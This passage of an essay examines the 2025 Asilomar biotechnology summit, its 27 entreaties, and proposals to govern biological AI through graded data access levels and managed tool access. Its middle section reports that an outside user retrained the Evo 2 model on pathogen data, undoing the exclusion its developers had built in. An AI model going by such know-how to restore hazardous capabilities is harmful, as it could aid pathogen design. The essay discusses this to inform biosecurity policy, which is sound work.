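The biologists of 1975 could not measure their risks either, but they agreed that the risks existed and ranked them in four grades. The 2025 participants disagreed about whether AI added any danger. They made more progress on narrower questions. The organisers had planned four working groups on AI, but Kosmehl says only two met. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that one group agreed that rules should adapt to each stage of the work, from access to data, through the design of algorithms,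 to making and using the molecules. Vicky Yao, a Rice computer scientist who co-led that group, said that scientists like her did not usually take part in policy conversations. The other group discussed how to keep data open to science without helping people misuse it.

### Organisms that are meant to get out

The argument over farm bacteria began from a problem with the 1975 rules, which treated an organism as safe if it stayed in the laboratory. Marken points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this standard no longer helps when the purpose is to release the organism. Jonathan Silberg, a Rice bioscientist, cited nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres of American farmland and engineered bacteria that cleaned up a phenol spill in Estonia in 1989. Marken described a possible future use, bacteria that live in concrete and repair its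 cracks.

Participants spent several hours on how to measure environmental risks. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told it did not. The participants began to sketch a graded scheme modelled on biosafety levels. On the first day, Kosmehl writes, the scheme had separate levels for managed places such as farms and for the wild. By the last day, some participants wanted to remove "safety" from its name so that the name would also reflect the benefits of release. Others were frustrated at how little they had settled. Silberg called the summit "the first leg of a relay race".

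Synthetic cells, which range from mixtures of biochemicals that cannot reproduce to cells with a complete genome, raised a different difficulty. Existing oversight tends to start from a listed organism or a known DNA sequence, and a cell assembled from parts may match neither. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues for looking at what such a system does and where people intend to use it. The developers at Asilomar seemed less worried. They told participants that cells this simple would behave as programmed and were for now too fragile to survive outdoors, although biologists had once been overconfident about the safety of their weakened *E. coli*.

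One participant said he would be happy to drink a preparation containing his own synthetic microbe. The historians in the room enjoyed the parallel with the 1975 conference, where a researcher said he had swallowed his engineered bacteria without ill effects.

### Who should decide

Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the US radio network NPR that it had been right to put the experts in a room in 1975, because so few people did the work that they could more or less keep it under control. But Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. The stakes are also higher now. The tools have become cheap, easy to use and widespread, which makes another meeting like the one in 1975 hard to imagine.

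Three months after the summit, Imperiale and Casadevall nevertheless called the 1975 conference a remarkable success and took it as evidence that humanity can act responsibly. That praise is consistent with Imperiale's worries if the success depended on conditions that have since disappeared. His two worries need different remedies, because inviting more kinds of people may make a decision fairer but does not bind someone in a distant laboratory who never agreed to it.

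Many of the Next Generation Leaders wanted to make the tools of biotechnology more widely available. In their opening statement they promised to put as much effort into accessible, equitable and democratic institutions as into the technology. Some proposed open-access laboratories where communities could develop biotechnology for their own needs. Cobb compares these ideas to the small, self-governing cooperatives that Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Mikhail Bakunin advocated in the nineteenth century. Such laboratories would give more people a say in what gets made, but would also increase the number of places that any safety agreement has to cover.

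Modesta Abugu, another of the Next Generation Leaders, left convinced that scientists could not steer biotechnology alone. Abugu (2025) wants ethicists, communicators, policymakers and community representatives to take part, with room for dissent, and considers public relations a poor substitute. Not everyone agreed, and one scientist told Kosmehl, "I don't want to be governed".

Shobita Parthasarathy told the BBC she suspected that scientists would use the event to show that they could spot problems themselves and did not need outsiders to control them (summarised in the Ford School's *Scientists meet for the 50 year anniversary of genetic science conference*, 2025). In 2026 Campos published an essay on a case where outsiders did get control. It describes the public hearing that Cambridge, Massachusetts, held on recombinant DNA in 1976, where a protester raised a sign reading "No recombination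 without representation!" (Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*). The summit's participants, whatever their backgrounds, had no city council to turn their conclusions into law.

### The research cuts

While the participants talked about restraint, the Trump administration was cutting US research funding. Campos had not expected to convene the summit at what felt like a historic moment in its own right. According to Cobb, the cuts made conversations over meals and late-night beers gloomier, but most people seemed to be in denial about them.

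Paul Friedrichs, who had headed the White House pandemic office under President Biden, asked those drafting statements to be careful how they discussed risk and to "highlight the promise of these technologies". Wain-Hobson could hardly imagine a more irresponsible remark. Friedrichs had some reason for concern, since politicians looking for savings could use scientists' warnings to justify cutting their funding. But the public cannot rely on scientists to govern themselves if they adjust their account of the dangers to protect their budgets.

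In 1975, fear of federal rules had instead made participants more willing to accept limits. In 2025, participants had little reason to expect new rules from Washington and good reason to fear for their grants. Kosmehl saw how much grants mattered when one attendee suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to avoid work with military uses. People laughed politely, and someone replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

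### Objections from outside and inside

On the second day of the summit, campaigners published an open statement against it, initially backed by 49 organisations and 41 individuals, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). GMWatch, which opposes genetically modified food, was a signatory. The signatories wanted an open debate involving all of society and rejected the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants" that favoured people who stood to gain. They also rejected self-governance in principle, arguing that governments should regulate biotechnology through bodies with political authority, independent funding and clearly defined duties.

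GMWatch reports that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied to attend and did not get in. Stevens and Newman acknowledge that the organisers invited some critics, and Kosmehl's presence supports this. The organisers also told participants to treat differing opinions as a source of strength. Any meeting of 300 has to turn people away, so the reasons for each choice matter. Stevens and Newman asked what the criteria were for becoming a Next Generation Leader and why the organisers had refused critics. Even a sympathetic participant, David Kong, wrote of "our own collective bubble" in *On Trust* (2025).

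Kosmehl's main complaint was about the discussions themselves. In Kosmehl's account, the common theme was the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and some working groups drifted into planning how to lobby ministers with success stories. Nobody asked why people had lost trust or whether the technology had done any damage, and participants attributed the risks to "bad actors" outside their own circle. Berg and Watson noticed something similar in the 1970s, when colleagues worried about everyone's experiments except their own. Kosmehl's account is one observer's impression, from someone who works for a campaign group, and the hours spent on environmental risk show that it was not true of every session.

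Richard Roberts's objection was the opposite of the campaigners'. A Nobel laureate who had also been at the 1975 conference, he thought the original meeting had been very good and was disappointed to find no "really clear agenda" in the new one. Berg and Baltimore had argued that their narrow agenda made agreement possible, and the summit gives that argument some support. Organisers who widen a meeting to satisfy critics like the campaigners will tend to disappoint people like Roberts.

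Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, wonders whether the lack of a joint statement was an admission of failure. The organisers, however, had promised no particular outcome. Campos had spoken of a different "spirit of Asilomar", which lay in meeting face to face, and Cobb thinks that arguments begun at the summit could be resolved later. Bossu also complains that nobody suggested a moratorium, but this overlooks that some attendees had already asked for one on mirror life.

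### What they did not discuss

Cobb says human gene editing, gene drives and gain-of-function research were barely debated. He says the organisers had not wanted these gaps, but that is hard to accept for human gene editing, because Stevens and Newman had noticed before the summit that it was missing from the programme. The organisers of the 1975 conference had also left it out, but those in 2025 had more excuse because a series of international summits, the latest in 2023, had dealt with the subject.

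A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself and so spreads through a wild population. It could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria in a region, with ecological effects that are hard to predict. Critics of gene drives were at Asilomar, but little debate developed. Cobb suggests that interest has declined partly because malaria vaccines now exist.

The silence on gain-of-function research is more serious. The organisers had put the subject on the programme, citing the continuing uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 and asking what policies could eliminate unnecessarily risky research. Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and longtime critic of such work who co-chaired the pathogens theme, told the meeting that outsiders often ask scientists what on earth they are doing, and that those outsiders deserve a serious answer. The Columbia University virologist Ian Lipkin asked for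 a better definition of the pathogens that should cause concern. The discussion does not seem to have got much further.

Cobb thinks people may have kept quiet about gain-of-function research partly because the summit concentrated on technological applications, and this research has no commercial ones. But participants discussed biological weapons at length, and those are not a commercial product either. Wain-Hobson blames fear of the NIH, which had backed experiments on bird flu viruses. He offers no direct evidence for this, but his comparison with mirror life is strong. Participants agreed to rule out an organism that nobody could make for perhaps ten years, but reached no agreement on altered viruses that, he says, have been in American laboratory freezers since 2011.

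## The 27 entreaties and what followed

Participants in the summit spent the next three months drafting, revising and endorsing texts online. On 2 June 2025 Campos told a meeting at Rice that 27 texts had gathered enough support, and the university library now keeps them in a public archive. Cobb recalls that no single priority had emerged from the sessions, and that people soon clearly could not agree even on one position paper for each theme. They wrote separate texts on narrower subjects instead.

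### What an endorsement was worth

A draft qualified as an entreaty once about 30 people, a tenth of the attendees, had signed it. According to Cernea Clark, authors counted towards the 30. The entreaty on AI has 21 authors, so it needed only nine other supporters. Cobb puts the number of drafts at nearly 30, and 27 qualified, so the threshold can have excluded very few. With at least 30 signatures each, the 27 entreaties had at least 810 in total, nearly three per attendee, so many people must have signed several.

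The organisers avoided the words "declaration" and "statement" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. An entreaty was only "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration". About 30 people therefore thought each published idea deserved consideration, and the other 270 may have had no interest in it. The threshold for the 2017 AI principles was 90% support.

The low threshold let minorities put their views on record, whereas Watson, Cohen and Lederberg lost the vote in 1975. Support could also run well above the minimum. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., *Science*, February 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the AI entreaty. That is about a third of the people who attended.

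### Whom the texts address

In August 2026, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis of all the entreaties in *Trends in Biotechnology*. They sorted them into six groups. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, a Making Science Public blog post about the article, lists the groups as regulatory, governance, release, data, research and community.

Cobb sorts the entreaties by intended reader. Those on biological weapons, synthetic cells, mirror life and the release of engineered organisms are fairly detailed and implicitly address people with power: leading scientists, funding agencies and governments. Others, such as those on Indigenous biotechnology and responsible innovation, call for community laboratories and new forms of ownership, and are aimed mainly at like-minded researchers and activists.

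The second kind is more radical, but readers could carry out some of it themselves. A group needs only money and a building to open a community laboratory, whereas governments would have to enact a ban on mirror life.

The texts also vary in form. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) includes a video recorded with participants in the sessions on Indigenous biotechnology. Kong also contributed a personal reflection on trust, and one group submitted AI-simulated debates. Most of these would be of little use to a regulator. The AI entreaty, which Cobb calls the most detailed, is a better test of what the format can achieve.

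### The AI entreaty

Bromberg, Altman and colleagues (2025), in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, expect AI to speed up discovery greatly. They also warn that it could make accidents more likely and help people develop biological weapons. Altman had doubted the second point at the summit, so either he changed his mind during the drafting or he was willing to sign a text he did not fully agree with.

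The entreaty keeps the sessions' idea that each stage of the work needs its own rules. Rice University lists the entreaty's main proposals. Developers would build safeguards into new tools, partly so that others could trace what the tools had produced. Companies that make DNA and other biological molecules to order would use "AI-resilient" screening, which catches new harmful designs as well as known ones. They would also log orders confidentially under a "selective revelation" protocol, which discloses only as much of a record as an inquiry requires.

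Screening is the oldest of these ideas, and its history suggests how long such a request can go unmet. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. A 2007 report set out the option of requiring companies to screen orders with approved software, an option that came to have wide industry support. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* finds that, nearly two decades later, the United States has still not implemented the requirement.

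*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes a Biden administration framework that made federal funding conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screen orders. The NIH used funding conditions in the same way for recombinant DNA in 1976. A later executive order from the Trump administration emphasised enforcement and wider coverage.

The entreaty's newest proposal is a set of "data access levels" modelled on biosafety levels. Rice University describes them as a way of sorting AI models by risk, although the name refers to data. Bromberg and colleagues did not think the levels would be enough alone, and wanted to combine them with watermarks, encryption, checks on users' credentials and warnings about users who cause concern. They also concede that many of the safeguards under discussion do not exist yet or have not been properly evaluated.

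### Why leaving data out was not enough

The working group on data access discussed Evo 2, a biological AI model, meaning one trained mainly on biological data such as genome or protein sequences. Evo 2 learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and it can predict and generate genome sequences. Its developers released it in February 2025, the month of the summit. To make it less useful for designing pathogens, they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

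Within a month, an outside user had added pathogen data back to the model and posted the altered version online. The developers had governed their own work responsibly, but they had released a model that others could modify, and the missing data was still public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes the point that a developer's restraint does not bind later users of the model.

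*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that the omission did have an effect while it lasted. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins from its training, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 was poor at predicting how well human viruses with altered genomes would function. Some members of Bloomfield's team then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

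These results show that the data matters to a model's performance and that someone who has the data can undo its removal. They do not show that any of the models could design a dangerous new virus. The evidence consists mostly of scores on prediction tests, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as early.

### Five levels of data

Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, Pannu and their colleagues concluded that somebody should control the most dangerous data before AI developers can get it. Four authors of the *Science* article, including Altman and Imperiale, had joined the AI entreaty, and the article expands its call for access levels. The group's longer paper sets out five "biosecurity data levels":

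| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses from families able to cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or evade detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
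| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, within a secure computing system |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening, with further checks such as facial recognition |

The genome sequence of a human virus would fall under level 1. Adding measurements of how readily the virus spreads would move the data to level 3, or to level 4 if the measurements showed that a variant spread better than the natural virus. The names are modeled on biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so level 3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

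At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not download the data or, if the data was highly hazardous, the weights of any model trained on it. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. But such systems have not yet had to support training large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

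*Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Pannu, estimates that the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data. The ranking depends on the stated assumption of Bloomfield and colleagues that measurements of what a virus does are especially valuable for training. They think cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. But they also point out that several existing models predict how well viruses will function from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, the scheme would put its strictest controls on the wrong data.

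### Who would enforce the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues do not want scientists to enforce the rules on themselves. They think "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate" here, because committees of researchers tend to lack objectivity about the research they oversee. They also rule out the NIH as the permanent overseer, since it funds much of the research.

Instead, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules assigning specific virus families, measurements and quantities of data to each level. Researchers would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying cases itself. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Companies would have to comply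 too, which would close a gap left by the NIH guidelines of 1976.

The scheme would cover only new data, which makes it easier to introduce because nobody has to recall files that thousands of people have already copied. It would not have stopped the user who altered Evo 2, because that user relied on existing data. The board could only slow the arrival of better data, and the benefit would depend on how much of the danger comes from measurements nobody has made yet.

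Supporters of open science have reason to worry about even this narrow version. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open data speeds up research and lets other scientists check the results. They also cite the NIH's screening of requests for human genetic data as a discouraging precedent. Its committees can take months, and some cancer researchers have complained of arbitrary or unexplained decisions, which are difficult or impossible to appeal. The guaranteed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent the same problems, and the government would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Small laboratories would get access to a publicly funded secure system.

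These provisions address the complaint about delay better than the one about intrusion. Under the stricter levels, the system would monitor how researchers type and move their cursors, and would need months to learn each person's habits. Scientists might put up with this for a few datasets. If those levels expanded to cover routine virology, many would probably choose another subject, including some who would have worked on vaccines.

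Neither Congress nor any funder or database appears to have adopted the levels. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that such controls could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is building the policy infrastructure for them or researching whether they would work. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could issue interim rules if Congress is slow, as it did for recombinant DNA. Other countries with large biology laboratories would eventually have to follow, since data crosses borders instantly. By June 2025, Campos had presented the summit's work at a workshop with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen.

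A rival approach controls access to the AI tools rather than the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends grading each tool by risk and checking users more strictly as the risk rises. It asks funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who host their tools this way. This approach has made more progress in practice. Jaime Yassif of NTI, who co-wrote the AI entreaty, points to managed access at CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development. But managed access works only if the developer keeps the tool on its own servers, and anyone could download Evo 2 for free.

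### Environmental safety levels

Participants had sketched a graded scheme for released organisms, called "environmental safety levels". To Kosmehl, the proposal to replace "safety" with a term that covered benefits was typical of the whole week.

The dispute mattered because biosafety levels indicate how much precaution an organism needs in the laboratory, however useful it may be. If a grade also reflected benefits, a promising but hazardous microbe might rate no worse than a harmless one of little use. Regulators must weigh benefits when they decide whether to allow a release, but they can do so more clearly if somebody has measured the hazard separately.

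One of the entreaties, "Identifying and Addressing the Risk of the Environmental Release of Organisms", focuses on that measurement. According to Rice University, it proposes characteristics for judging any organism "across the tree of life": what harm it might do, whether that harm is measurable, and how to reduce it. The entreaty presents this list as incomplete. Researchers would still need to agree on how to turn the characteristics into grades before a farmer or an official could look up the rules for a particular microbe.

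### Promises and requests

Making Science Public doubts that entreaties can lead to rules. It draws on speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied what people do by saying things. A promise is a "commissive", because it commits the speaker to something, while a request is a "directive", because it tries to get someone else to act. On this account, the scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH had the authority to turn that promise into rules for everyone on its grants. People who sign an entreaty promise nothing, so regulators have no commitment to turn into rules. The 27 texts may be more honest than a forced consensus, but their signatories are much harder to hold to account.

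The data proposal fits part of this description. It calls for action by Congress, funders and foreign governments, but its authors do not commit to restricting their own data in the meantime. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues stopped their experiments first, so the NIH took over a pause that laboratories were already observing. No such pause covers the virus data that laboratories are producing now.

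Regulators still have something to work with. The most useful thing the NIH took from the 1975 statement was its scheme for matching precautions to risks. An agency could adopt the five data levels in the same way, whether or not any scientist had promised to observe them. In their 1974 letter, the biologists had also asked for the NIH advisory committee that went on to write the guidelines.

Evo 2 fits the critique even less well. Its developers voluntarily accepted a restriction that made their model somewhat less capable, and one outsider undid the effect within weeks. When so many people can repeat or alter a piece of work, a promise from those who did it first achieves less than it did in 1974, so it makes sense to ask for rules that cover everyone.

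More than 100 experts discussed AI in nuclear and biological security at a different Asilomar meeting in April 2026. The conference's secretariat then adopted a single set of principles based on the discussion, and Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published them as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. One document is easier to cite than 27, but because the secretariat adopted it in its own name, it is weaker evidence of what the experts would accept than an entreaty with a hundred signatures.

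Cobb defends the entreaties as "beginnings, not conclusions", from a summit that attempted far more than the 1975 conference. The AI entreaty supports this view, since a detailed proposal followed within a year. But Bloomfield, Pannu and several of their co-authors had already called for governance of biological AI in *Science* in 2024, and might have written the proposal without the entreaty. They also interpret the entreaty's support for their proposal generously when they write that more than 100 researchers "endorsed data controls". Those researchers signed a long text that included data levels as one of several suggestions, and they did not have to agree with all of it to sign.

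Other entreaties are at a much earlier stage. Two deal with biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals such as the woolly mammoth. Both set out the arguments on each side and express hope that the two camps can overcome their differences by working together. Cobb is not sure any compromise exists.
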